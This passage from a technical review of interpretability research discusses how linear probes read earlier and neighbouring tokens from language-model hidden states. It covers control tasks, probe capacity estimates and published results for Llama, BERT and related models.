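Probing an untrained network tests whether the architecture alone makes a token readable. Probes on Kim's untrained transformer did worse than the bigram baseline, so the record of the previous token in the trained one must come from training. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found the reverse with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes words one at a time. They trained classifiers to name a neighboring word from a list of about 1,000, and the classifiers did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. This is probably because an LSTM passes each word on to the next step even with random weights, whereas an untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly. At the positions Kim tested, 512 to 1,023, the previous token would get less than 0.2% of that attention. An untrained control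 therefore needs the same architecture as the model under study.

The control's result can also depend on how much data the probe gets. In Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech test, a classifier on an untrained LSTM scored 93.8% with all the training data and 74.5% with 1% of it, compared with 89.9% and 81.8% for choosing each word's most common tag. With plenty of data, the classifier could apparently identify neighboring words and memorize which tags went with them.

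Shuffling the labels across all positions breaks every link between vectors and answers. A probe trained on shuffled labels can learn only how common each token is, so a high score on held-out text points to a leak between training and test data or some other error. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) used this control for small transformers that follow links around a random cycle of 16 nodes. It works well there because each prompt has a new cycle, so no node predicts the next one across prompts. In ordinary text, a probe can guess *New* from *York*, but shuffling breaks that link too, so this control can't detect guessing from the current token.

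Shuffling labels only within groups of similar examples can help separate what the model stores from what a probe can guess. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it. For previous tokens, the equivalent is to shuffle the previous-token labels among all occurrences of the same current token, such as *York*. The control probe can still learn that *New* is likely to come before *York*, but not which occurrences it preceded. This control fails for rare tokens because shuffling changes nothing when a token occurs only once.

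Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, went further and replaced the labels altogether. They gave every word a random part of speech, the same one each time it occurred, and trained probes to predict these made-up tags. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. They call the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity. On ELMo, a model built from LSTMs, they found:

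| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

For previous tokens, the random label must depend on the current token. Randomly renaming the previous tokens would only reorder the rows of *W* and leave the best possible loss unchanged. When the labels depend on the current token, the control measures how well the probe can identify *York* and look up a memorized answer. The probe needs this ability to guess *New*, but the control doesn't measure how often guessing helps in real text. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning, but the gain is a better measure of what the vector adds.

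### Random strings

When the tokens in a string are drawn independently at random, the other tokens don't help in guessing a given one. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, the best possible guess has an expected loss of 6.91 nats at every offset. If a probe does better on held-out strings, the vector must contain information about the token at that offset. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a test of this kind, with one linear probe for each position in number sequences such as 2 1 7 5 10 5. The probes were close to perfect on simple recurrent networks and less accurate at some positions on LSTMs and a related design.

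Those networks had been trained on such sequences, but Llama models were trained on text, and their attention heads may behave differently on random tokens. Random strings also contain few names or multi-token words for the early layers to combine, so a test on them would probably miss most of the erasure effect and make fragments like *el* seem to last longer than they do in ordinary text. Success on random strings shows that the model can carry a token forward, but failure could be due to the strange input or to a probe that was trained on ordinary text and doesn't transfer.

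A compromise is to keep ordinary text but analyze separately the positions where the baseline gave the true previous token a probability below, say, 1%. The gain is a poor measure for these positions, because selecting positions where the baseline did badly inflates it. Raw accuracy works well, since guessing from the current token would almost never be right.

### How powerful should the probe be?

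Researchers disagree about how much a probe should be able to learn. Hewitt and Liang worry that a powerful probe learns the task itself. They argue that if a vector preserves its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data could learn any task from it. The table above supports them, since the MLP was only 0.1 points better on real tags but 21.6 points better on random ones.

Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe available, because a probe's loss gives a lower bound on mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They see no difference between learning the task and finding the information in the vector. They also object that control tasks penalize memorization, which is a normal part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, although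 another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by their argument, a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about BERT, because BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information as the sentence. They call for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract. Hewitt and colleagues reply that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. They use Xu and colleagues' definition and treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores the information.

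A limited probe is more useful for studying earlier tokens, because an unlimited probe's curve would be flat across nearly all layers of a causal model. The probe learning the task itself is also less of a concern here, because much of what it can learn without context is which tokens tend to precede which, and calculating the gain subtracts that.

A weak probe, on the other hand, can miss a token that is there. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A linear probe's failure therefore shows only that the token is not linearly readable. Recent work has not settled on one remedy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the answer to overly powerful probes. *Beyond Decodability*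 (2026) proposes predicting the vector from the property instead of the property from the vector. Applied to earlier tokens, this would measure how much of the vector at *Tower* depends on *el*. Like comparing nearest neighbors, though, it could miss a token stored in a few small dimensions.

It is best to choose the linear family before seeing any results, because attention heads and MLPs also start with linear maps. An MLP probe is best reported separately. Limiting the rank of *W* brings the test closer to what one head can do. When Hewitt and Liang cut their linear probe to rank 10, accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 97.0% on real tags, but from 71.2% to 64.0% on random tags. Each head in Llama-2-7b works with 128 dimensions, so a natural choice for a previous-token probe would be rank 128, which needs only 4.6 million weights instead of 131 million. If its gain is much smaller than the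 full probe's, no single head could pass on everything that is linearly readable at that position.

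## How many earlier tokens can be read in causal models, and at which layers

The vectors in a transformer are wide enough for linear probes to read dozens or even hundreds of earlier tokens from a single position. There is little evidence on how many tokens trained language models store in this form. Published linear probes on ordinary language models go back only three tokens.

### How many tokens fit

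Suppose a model stores *k* tokens in a vector of *d* dimensions by adding up one direction per token. The direction depends on both the token and its offset, so *el* at offset −1 and *el* at offset −2 have different directions. Each direction is a random vector of length 1. Writing $u_{i,v}$ for the direction of token *v* at offset *i*, the hidden state is

$$h_t = \sum_{i=-(k-1)}^{0} u_{i,\,x_{t+i}}$$

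The output of a previous-token head in layer 1 has roughly this form. The probe for offset *i* uses the directions $u_{i,v}$ as the rows of its weight matrix, so a candidate's score is the dot product of its direction with $h_t$.

The right token scores 1 for matching itself, plus some noise from the other stored tokens. A wrong candidate gets only noise. The dot product of two random directions has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. A wrong candidate's score is the sum of *k* such products, so its variance is *k*/*d*. Any one wrong candidate is unlikely to score high, but a vocabulary of *V* tokens has *V* − 1 of them. The highest of *V* draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the right token usually wins as long as

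$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\,\sqrt{2\ln V} < 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k < \frac{d}{2\ln V}$$

For Llama-2-7b, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the limit is 4,096 / 20.75, or about 197 earlier tokens. Kim's 12-layer transformer has 768 dimensions and uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its limit is about 35. Width matters much more than vocabulary size. Llama-3-8b has the same width as Llama-2-7b and four times the vocabulary, but its limit is about 174.

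Accuracy declines gradually as *k* approaches the limit, because the right token's score is noisy too. With 197 tokens stored in Llama-2-7b, the right one would score highest about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy would reach 99% with roughly half as many.

The estimate assumes that the vector contains only these tokens, all with equal weight, but real hidden states contain much more. If everything else also acts as random noise, a token is readable when its direction accounts for more than $2\ln V/d$ of the vector's squared length. This threshold is about 0.5% in Llama-2-7b and 2.8% in the 12-layer transformer. The estimate also treats all tokens as equally likely. Real text is partly predictable, so a probe can work with a weaker signal. But similar tokens tend to have similar embeddings, which makes them easier to confuse than random directions.

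A model could in principle hold more than *d*/(2 ln *V*) tokens by using directions that are not random. For example, it could give each offset its own two dimensions and arrange the 32,000 tokens around a circle. The offsets would not interfere with each other, the right token would always score highest, and 4,096 dimensions would hold 2,048 tokens. However, the right token would score only about 0.00000002 higher than its neighbors on the circle, which is far too small a difference for a network that computes with 16-bit numbers. Random directions are more realistic because they tolerate noise.

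The assumption that a hidden state is a sum with one term per token is partly true. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) shows how to split a hidden state into one contribution from each input token plus a term for the accumulated biases. The split treats attention as a weighted sum and replaces each neuron's activation function with a straight line fitted at the current input. But *el*'s contribution depends on the attention weights and the slopes of those lines, which both change with the text. A linear probe has a fixed row for *el*, so it can use only the part of the contribution that stays the same across texts.

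### Vectors trained to hold text

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text one vector can hold when it is used only for that purpose. They froze the language model, put a separate trainable vector in front of each text, and adjusted that vector by gradient descent until the model could reproduce the text from it. They counted a length as a success if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly, given the vector and the true preceding tokens.

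The table compares their results with the random-direction estimate. The last column gives their storage bound, which is the number of bits in the vector divided by the number needed to specify one token. It assumes 16 bits per dimension.

| Model | Width | Random-direction estimate | Random words, tokens | Books, tokens | Storage bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 35 | 65 | 80 | 787 |
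| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 95 | 139 | 160 | 2,098 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 87 | 316 | 512 | 1,931 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 174 | 792 | 1,568 | 3,862 |

The random-word results are the fairer comparison, because the model can't guess random words from its knowledge of English. They exceed the estimate by a factor of 1.5 to 4.5. This is consistent with the estimate, which assumes a reader with one linear map per offset. Here the reader is a whole language model, which reads the vector again at every step and also takes the preceding tokens as input. The two models of width 2,048 differ by more than a factor of two, so capacity measured this way depends heavily on the network that reads the vector.

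Kuratov and colleagues also found that total reduction in log loss is a more stable measure of capacity than the number of tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector reduced total log loss by nearly the same amount on books, recent fan fiction and random words, with a spread of about 7%. Predictable text needs less of this reduction per token, so the vector can hold more tokens of it. The number of readable tokens will vary with the text in the same way, which is a good reason to report the gains in nats as well.

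*ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) comes closer to measuring offsets. A second network takes the final hidden state of Pythia-410M, a vector with 1,024 dimensions, and decodes the text backward from the newest token. The position of its first mistake shows how far back the text can be recovered. Li trained this decoder on 7 billion tokens with Pythia frozen, then trained both networks together on another 3 billion. Pythia learned to store text for the decoder during the joint training, so the results do not describe the original language model.

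On 8-token Wikipedia passages, the decoder got an average of 6.5 tokens right before its first mistake. The average rose to 10.9 for 16-token passages, then fell slowly to 7.4 for 256-token passages. The decoder reproduced 45% of the 16-token passages perfectly but only 2% of the 32-token ones.

This is much less than the random-direction estimate of 47 tokens for this width. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because one mistake ends the run. If the decoder had an independent 90% chance of getting each token right, the average run in a long passage would be nine tokens, even though the decoder would still get 90% of the tokens right much farther back. Li's other results suggest that the record does fade, since a score for the overlap between decoded and original tokens fell from 0.93 for 16-token passages to 0.28 for 256-token ones.

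Some of this reach comes from patterns of English the decoder has learned. Li found that the newest token was the hardest to decode correctly, because the decoder has no neighboring tokens to use. When it decodes each of the other tokens, it can use the ones it already has. A conditional gain would subtract this help.

Training also affects which tokens a vector keeps. Li's training favored recent tokens because the target was often only the last part of a passage. SONAR, a sentence autoencoder whose vectors also have 1,024 dimensions, reproduced more of the content of 64-token passages. But the run of recent tokens it reproduced exactly shrank sharply for passages longer than 32 tokens.

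### The previous token in a 12-layer transformer

Ordinary language models get no such training, so their vectors may hold far fewer tokens. The best measurement for a plain transformer is Kim's probe, which covers only the previous token (offset −1). Its loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10, 59% below the bigram baseline's loss, to 3.98 nats at layer 12, 24% below it.

Kim describes the change as abrupt. Some of it may come from the current token becoming harder to read, because the measure is not the conditional gain. The previous token is still readable at the top of the network, but much less so.

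The loss at the lower layers appears only as a plotted curve, but a related model shows how early the previous token can become readable. In the two-slot design by Monea and colleagues, the loss for reading the previous token from the prediction slots was 1.28 nats at layer 1 and 4.29 nats at the top layer. A loss of 1.28 nats means a typical probability of 28% for the right token, so one layer of attention is enough to make the previous token very readable. The prediction slots start from a placeholder instead of the current token's embedding, which may leave more room for the previous token than a plain transformer has.

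In the prediction stack of one of Kim's two-stack models, the loss for the previous token rose from 2.70 nats at layer 5 to 4.35 at layer 12, a transition Kim describes as gradual.

The current token becomes harder to read with depth even in Kim's untrained networks, probably because every block adds to the residual stream and the original embedding makes up a shrinking share of the vector. A falling curve at offset 0 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to discard the current token.

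### Up to three tokens back in Llama-2-7b

Feucht and colleagues' probes predict tokens as far back as offset −3. If the probes are more accurate at a later layer than at the embedding, the difference comes from what the model added after the embedding.

The probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell smoothly through the layers of Llama-2-7b when tested on 273,000 unseen tokens from the Pile. Feucht and colleagues describe this as gradual forgetting, and plot the curves without listing values. They do give a rate for factual prompts with a one-token subject, where the probes recovered the token just before the subject nearly 100% of the time.

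A smooth average can hide sharp changes at individual tokens, because it combines positions that lose information about earlier tokens with positions that retain it through more layers. The slow decline in Llama-2-7b and the late drop in Kim's transformer may therefore be more alike than their curves look. The two curves also use different measures, one accuracy and the other log loss.

Rizwan and colleagues found that the loss of their probes for the current token rose with depth, peaked in roughly the middle half of the network, and then fell. They interpret this as a temporary change in how the model encodes the token. A probe's score at one middle layer can therefore understate what the probe could read at later layers, so a count of readable tokens should cover the whole depth of the model.

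The Pile curves give raw accuracy without a baseline, so they do not show how many earlier tokens Llama-2-7b stores. Part of the accuracy at offsets −2 and −3 could come from guessing, especially in common phrases.

### Longer texts from one vector

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, looked much farther back than three tokens, but with a nonlinear decoder. They trained a small network to turn the last token's hidden state at one layer into input embeddings for a second, frozen language model, which then wrote out the text. They trained the network on 640,000 Wikipedia passages and tested it on 1,000 others.

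The decoder recovered about half of the words in 16-token passages. The table gives the overlap with the original text, from 0 to 1, at each model's best layer.

| Model | Best layer | Layers in the model | Overlap of single words | Overlap of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 26 | 28 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 32 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 32 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 28 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

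In three of the four models, the best layer for recovering earlier tokens is in the lower or middle part of the network. In Gemma-7B, it is two below the top, like the layer in Kim's transformer where the previous token could still be recovered well. There may be no general rule about which depth is best.

The overlap fell as the passages got longer. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 0.60 for 8 tokens and 0.36 for 64. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.30 for both 128 and 256 tokens. The overlap can overstate how many tokens the vector stores, because the measure counts a word as a match wherever it appears, and any two long English passages share many uses of *the* and *of*. An overlap of 0.30 for 256 tokens therefore doesn't show that the vector stores 77 of them.

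The decoder can also produce correct words from the topic alone. In one example, the original text was about submissions to the 37th Academy Awards and mentioned 18 films. The decoder wrote a similar sentence about the 80th Academy Awards and 14 films. The vector contained the subject of the passage, but this output gives no evidence that *37* or *18* could be read from it. Zhao and colleagues did rule out pure guessing, since performance fell sharply when they paired vectors with unrelated passages.

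These scores probably underestimate what a nonlinear decoder could recover. Performance kept rising as the training set grew from 10,000 to 640,000 passages, although the last doubling helped less. Further training that also updated the second language model added 0.03 to the single-word overlap. Even so, the vectors a model computes store far less than a vector can hold. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector optimized for the purpose can carry 792 tokens of random words, while decoding the vector the model computes for 16 tokens of Wikipedia recovered about half the words.

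### Counting readable offsets

A count needs a threshold, because tiny gains can appear at many offsets. One reasonable rule is to count an offset if the hidden state removes at least a tenth of the log loss that remains once one knows all the tokens after the target, up to and including the current one. With the conditional gain $G_{-k}^{(l)}$ and the loss *L* as defined for the tokens farther back, the count at layer *l* is the number of offsets $k \geq 1$ for which

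$$G_{-k}^{(l)} \geq 0.1 \times L(x_{t-k}\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)$$

The one-tenth threshold is arbitrary, so it makes sense to report the count for a few others too. A relative threshold is better than a fixed number of nats because the baseline's loss varies between offsets and vocabularies. The gain should also be larger than the difference between repeated training runs.

The count of readable earlier tokens would mean little without the restriction to linear probes, because of Nikolaou and colleagues' proof. Their recovery algorithm does not provide a count either, because it needs the earlier tokens as input. It finds the token at one position by trying vocabulary entries after the true preceding text until one reproduces the observed vector.

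The table applies the rule to the published results.

| Model | Evidence | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's 12-layer transformer | Offset −1 only; 59% of the baseline's loss removed at layer 10, 24% at layer 12 | At least 1 at both layers |
| Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b | Accuracy for offsets −1 to −3, no baseline | Unmeasured |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B | Word overlap from a nonlinear decoder, not separated by offset | Unmeasured |

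Kim's probe did not get the current token as an extra input, but adding it could not raise the loss of a well-trained probe, so offset −1 would still pass. For the Llama models, offset −1 would very likely pass at some layer, because recovery of the token before one-token subjects is near-perfect. There is too little evidence to say the same of offsets −2 and −3.

No one has tested whether tokens beyond offset −3 can be read in ordinary language models. Nor has anyone tested any offset in models much larger than 8 billion parameters, or in the models that companies have released since Llama 3. The largest model in which Kim probed the previous token has 327 million parameters outside the vocabulary tables and uses separate stacks for storage and prediction. At the top of its storage stack, the probe's loss was 1.98 or 1.99 nats, depending on the training run, compared with 2.03 in a smaller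 version. The previous token was therefore only slightly easier to read in the larger model, but both models are tiny by current standards.

A first measurement would take little compute. Feucht and colleagues needed 6 to 8 hours per probe, so probes for offsets −4 to −10 at a single layer of Llama-2-7b would take 42 to 56 GPU-hours. Covering all 34 depths would take 1,428 to 1,904 GPU-hours. A sensible start would be a few layers in the lower half, where Zhao and colleagues had the most success with Llama models, adding the remaining layers if the gains are still large at offset −10.

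A model can use distant text even if few earlier tokens can be read from a single position. When Kim restricted every attention layer of the 12-layer transformer to the nearest 64 positions, its loss rose by about 0.36 nats per token, so the model does use text from farther back. Later positions can get that text by attending to the positions where the tokens occurred. A position needs its own record of earlier tokens only when their combination matters, as in matching *D* and *urs* in "Dursley".

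## Reading neighbouring tokens in bidirectional models

In a causal model, the vector at *Tower* is the same whatever comes after it, so a probe for offset +1 can only measure how well the model predicts *is*. In a bidirectional model, an attention head can copy *is* from the next position, so the same probe measures how well the vector at *Tower* encodes a token the model has read. The best measurements of this kind are from 2019 and 2020. In BERT, probes can often recover the words on either side, most accurately in the lower layers, but accuracy falls quickly beyond the immediate neighbours. No one appears to have repeated these measurements on newer bidirectional models.

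### What changes when a position sees both sides

A probe for offset +1 still needs a baseline, which can come from ordinary bigram counts of how often each token follows *Tower*. In a bidirectional model, a probe can also use information from one side to guess a token on the other. At *York* in "New York City", the vector may contain *City*, and a probe could infer *New* from that. Showing that the vector records *New* separately requires giving *City* to both the probe and the baseline.

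A simple test for copying is to replace *is* with an unrelated token and run the model again. A probe that reads the next token from the vector will output the replacement, while one that predicts the next token from *Tower* will give much the same output as before.

The training target is different too, since a masked model predicts the token at the position itself. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random and scores the model only on those. It replaces 80% of them with a mask token and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. When a scored position has an ordinary token instead of the mask, that token is wrong about half the time, so the model can't just copy it to the top layer and has to use the neighboring tokens to check it.

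In a bidirectional model, a position can also lose its own token and recover it through attention, because the vectors at *el* and *is* may also contain *Tower*. In a causal model, positions before *Tower* cannot attend to it, so if a block actually removed *Tower* from the vector at its own position, later layers could not recover it there.

### One architecture, three training tasks

Voita and colleagues isolated the effect of the training task by training the same network for translation, language modeling and masked language modeling, with the same data and initial weights. The network has six layers, 512-dimensional vectors, eight heads per layer and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Their plots show models trained on 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs, though the two language models used only the English side. The findings also held for English-French, for training sets of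 2.5 to 38 million pairs, and for other initial weights. Changing the task altered the vectors much more than changing the initial weights did.

For translation, they studied the encoder, which processes the source sentence. It is bidirectional but predicts nothing itself. A second network, the decoder, uses the encoder's vectors to write the translation.

| Training task | What a position sees | What its top vector is for | Current token, from bottom to top |
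|---|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | Itself and earlier tokens | Predicting the next token | Fades |
| Translation | The whole sentence | Informing the decoder | Fades much less |
| Masked language modeling | The whole sentence | Predicting the token at this position | Fades, then recovers in the top two layers |

Voita and colleagues measured the importance of neighbouring tokens by counting how often the vectors closest to a given one had the same token next to them. In the language model, the previous token became less important with depth while the next token became more important. In the masked model, the importance of the neighbours rose up to the second layer and then fell. They interpret this rise and fall as two stages, in which the model first collects context and then uses it to reconstruct the token.

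Two methods showed the loss and recovery of the current token. One was the mutual information estimate based on clusters. The other took 1,000 occurrences of a word, added 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar embeddings, and checked how often a vector's closest neighbours belonged to the same word. In the language model and the translation encoder, the vectors for *is*, *are*, *was* and *were* mixed together, while the masked model separated them.

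The translation encoder also attends to the whole sentence but doesn't show this loss and recovery, so bidirectional attention alone is not enough to cause it. The masked training task is the likely cause. The difference between the language model and the masked model is harder to interpret because they differ in both attention mask and training target.

The masked model rebuilds tokens even in ordinary text, where none are hidden. During training, it can't distinguish the 1.5% of positions that show the right token and count toward the loss from the 85% that don't count, so it has to treat them the same way and rebuild tokens everywhere.

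Both methods can miss a token that a probe could still read, so the dip in the middle layers doesn't prove that the token was gone. The same applies to the falling importance of neighbours above layer 2.

The training task also affects which tokens influence their neighbors. Voita and colleagues stopped other positions from attending to a token at one layer and measured how much the vectors at those positions changed. Rare tokens had the most influence at every layer of the language model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model, possibly because training with corrupted text had taught it not to rely on a surprising token before checking its context. To test this, they trained new translation and language models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, and the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared. In a bidirectional model, a position's record of its neighbors may therefore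 depend on how developers corrupted the training text.

### How far BERT's vectors reach

Brunner and colleagues trained linear maps and MLPs on single hidden states in BERT to recover the input tokens at offsets from −3 to +3. Accuracy fell with distance and depth, and was much lower for every neighbouring token than for the current one. It also differed between left and right neighbours, even though BERT's training task treats both sides alike. They plot the success rates for each layer but don't list the values.

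The decline with depth may be partly due to Brunner and colleagues' method, which lets a map find a neighbouring token by its position number alone. They cite earlier work showing that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3. That would make this shortcut less effective in higher layers, even if the information about neighbouring tokens stayed the same.

In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) avoided this problem by having the probe choose from 8,282 words instead of the tokens in the input. They trained one classifier per offset and layer on 43,124 examples from an English web corpus, and averaged the results over five runs. They also tested ELMo, which combines a left-to-right and a right-to-left LSTM. ELMo's word embeddings contain no context, so the probe's accuracy on them shows how well it can guess a neighbour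 from the current word alone.

| Offset | BERT, best layer | BERT, accuracy | ELMo, best layer's accuracy | ELMo, word embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.8% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| −1 | 2 | 51.2% | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| +1 | 3 | 62.3% | 43.7% | 12.1% |
| −2 and +2, average | 6 | 24.2% | 21.5% | 7.6% |
| −3 and +3, average | 4 or 5 | 14.7% | 12.8% | 5.6% |

Accuracy for the neighbors was between 6% and 12% at layer 0, BERT's embedding layer. At every offset, it rose in the layers above and fell again toward the top. This agrees with the rise and fall in Voita and colleagues' masked model, although BERT's best layer for the immediate neighbors, 2 or 3 of 12, is proportionally lower. Accuracy for the current word fell steadily up to layer 11.

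Accuracy was 11 points higher for the next word than for the previous one. Guessing explains little of this gap, since the difference on ELMo's word embeddings was less than a point. Accuracy for the next word peaks at BERT's layer 3, and Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that an earlier study found an attention head in that layer that attends specifically to the next token.

These percentages probably understate what is in the vectors. At the embedding layer the vector fully determines the current word, apart from words that BERT splits into pieces, but the probe got 15% of current words wrong. The training set has only about five examples per word, and many words occur just once. If 85% is the most this probe can achieve, its 62% accuracy on the next word is nearly three-quarters of the maximum.

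The classifier had a nonlinear hidden layer of 64 units, so its results don't strictly show that a word is linearly readable. It is also small, with about 580,000 weights, compared with 6.4 million for a full linear probe on the same task. A linear probe could do better or worse, depending on whether the narrow hidden layer reduces accuracy more than the nonlinearity improves it.

This kind of probe can clearly read a word's immediate neighbours from its representation in BERT. The evidence is weaker for words two and three positions away. The probe's accuracy on these was two to three times what the current word alone allows, but it may have inferred them from nearer words. Kunz and Kuhlmann didn't give the baseline the words in between, so their results don't show whether BERT stores the more distant words separately.

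They mainly wanted to criticize other probing research. If a vector contains the neighbouring words, a classifier might work out grammatical relations from those words, even if BERT had not represented any grammar. They call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that no existing baseline can rule it out.

### A small contribution can still be readable

The current token is much easier to recover than its neighbors, even at the last layer. Brunner and colleagues' linear map recovered 93% of current tokens at BERT's last layer when the lookup was restricted to tokens in the same input. When the vectors were compared directly with input embeddings, without a trained map, they stayed close to their own embeddings up to layer 4, and the success rate then fell steadily.

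They also measured how much each input token contributes to a hidden state. Their method, gradient attribution, asks how far the vector at position *t* would move if one changed the input embedding at position *j* very slightly. Dividing by the total over all input positions gives a share:

$$c_{j,t}^{(l)} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial h_t^{(l)} / \partial h_j^{(0)} \right\rVert}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial h_t^{(l)} / \partial h_k^{(0)} \right\rVert}$$

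The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. With 58 tokens in an average input, an equal share would be 1.7%, so after layer 12 the position's own token still contributed about six times as much as an average one. It was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two, another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

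The linear map failed at only 7% of positions in the last layer, so at least 23% of the time it recovered the current token even though another token had contributed more to the vector. By the random-direction estimate, identifying one token out of 58 in a 768-dimensional vector requires that token's direction to account for only about 1% of the vector's squared length. A share of the gradient is a different quantity, but a token with a small share can also be easy to identify.

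The exact shares depend on how they are defined. For an earlier version of the work, *On the Validity of Self-Attention as Explanation in Transformer Models* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases and counted only changes that affected its final answer. By that measure, the median share of the position's own token was 42.6% after layer 1 and 7.5% after layer 11.

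The later version also broke down the contributions by distance. The nearest tokens contributed the most at the first, middle and last layers. Their influence was strongest in the early layers, while the influence of tokens more than ten positions away was strongest in the deeper ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann's peaks fit this pattern, since the words next to the probed one were most readable at layers 2 and 3 and more distant words at layers 4 to 6.

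Attribution measures how sensitive the vector is to a token, but it can't replace a probe, because a token can change the vector a lot without being identifiable from it. For example, *river* before *bank* may move the vector toward the waterside sense of *bank*, as *muddy* or *grassy* would. A probe could then recover that sense but not which word came before *bank*.

More recent work on the current token suggests that part of the decline with depth comes from a change in how the token is encoded. Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear and nonlinear classifiers on 25 models, including BERT, DeBERTa and Llama-3.1, to predict the dictionary form of the current word. The models encoded it linearly in the early layers and less linearly in the later ones. Brunner and colleagues' linear maps may have performed about as well as their MLPs only because choosing among 58 tokens is much easier than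 choosing from a whole vocabulary.

### Surrounding words at the last layer

Neighbouring tokens are harder to read near the top of BERT, but the vectors there still contain a lot of information about them. Klafka and Ettinger used MLP classifiers and five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" to compare the final layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT, OpenAI's first causal transformer. The subject is at offset +1 from the first *the*, −1 from the verb, −2 from the second *the* and −3 from the object, so testing how well it can be read from each of these words gives results for four offsets.

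Classifiers performed at chance on GPT's vectors for words before the subject, because a causal model can't use later words. From words after the subject, they could recover its number, gender and animacy almost perfectly, though accuracy declined slightly with distance. With BERT's vectors, classifiers recovered number and animacy well from words on both sides of the subject, but gender only about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. BERT therefore seems to pass some properties of a word to the vectors of other words but largely leave out other properties.

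Identifying the subject from 30 candidates was harder. BERT's accuracy was about the same at every word except the subject itself. ELMo's accuracy dropped sharply at the determiners and the object. In GPT, the subject was easiest to identify from the second *the*, two positions later, rather than from the subject's own vector. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, offers a possible reason. In BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, the vectors of common words like *the* and *of* varied more between contexts than those of almost any other words. A word like *the* carries little information of its own, so its vector may have more room for information about the words around it.

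Klafka and Ettinger then lengthened the sentences, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". The results for number, gender and animacy hardly changed in BERT and GPT, though ELMo's vector at the object revealed less about the subject. This suggests that the transformers carry information about the subject because of its role in the sentence, not just because it is nearby. A probe trained on whatever token is at a fixed offset can miss this, because in natural text the subject may be two words back in one sentence and seven in the next.

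High accuracy at picking a word from 30 nouns is weak evidence that the vector identifies the exact word, because a classifier can succeed from a few of the word's broad properties. Kunz and Kuhlmann's classifier, by contrast, had to choose from thousands of candidates.

### Masked diffusion models and converted causal models

The probes for neighbouring words covered only two bidirectional models, BERT and ELMo, both from 2018. No published probe appears to identify neighbouring tokens in ModernBERT (a 2024 successor to BERT), in causal models converted to bidirectional attention, or in masked diffusion models, which generate text by starting from a sequence of mask tokens and filling them in over many steps.

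Catruna and Radoi (2026) provide the closest recent evidence in *Induction in Both Directions*. They trained small causal and masked diffusion models with the same architecture of one to three attention layers and no MLPs. Each test sequence was 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens. To fill in a masked token, the model had to find the matching position in the other copy, which is a form of induction.

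The diffusion models with two or three layers learned to do this equally well whether the other copy came before or after the mask. Each had one first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token and another that attended mainly to the next. In the two-layer models, the repetition gave a benefit of roughly 3.7 nats, and disabling either head reduced it by about 2 nats.

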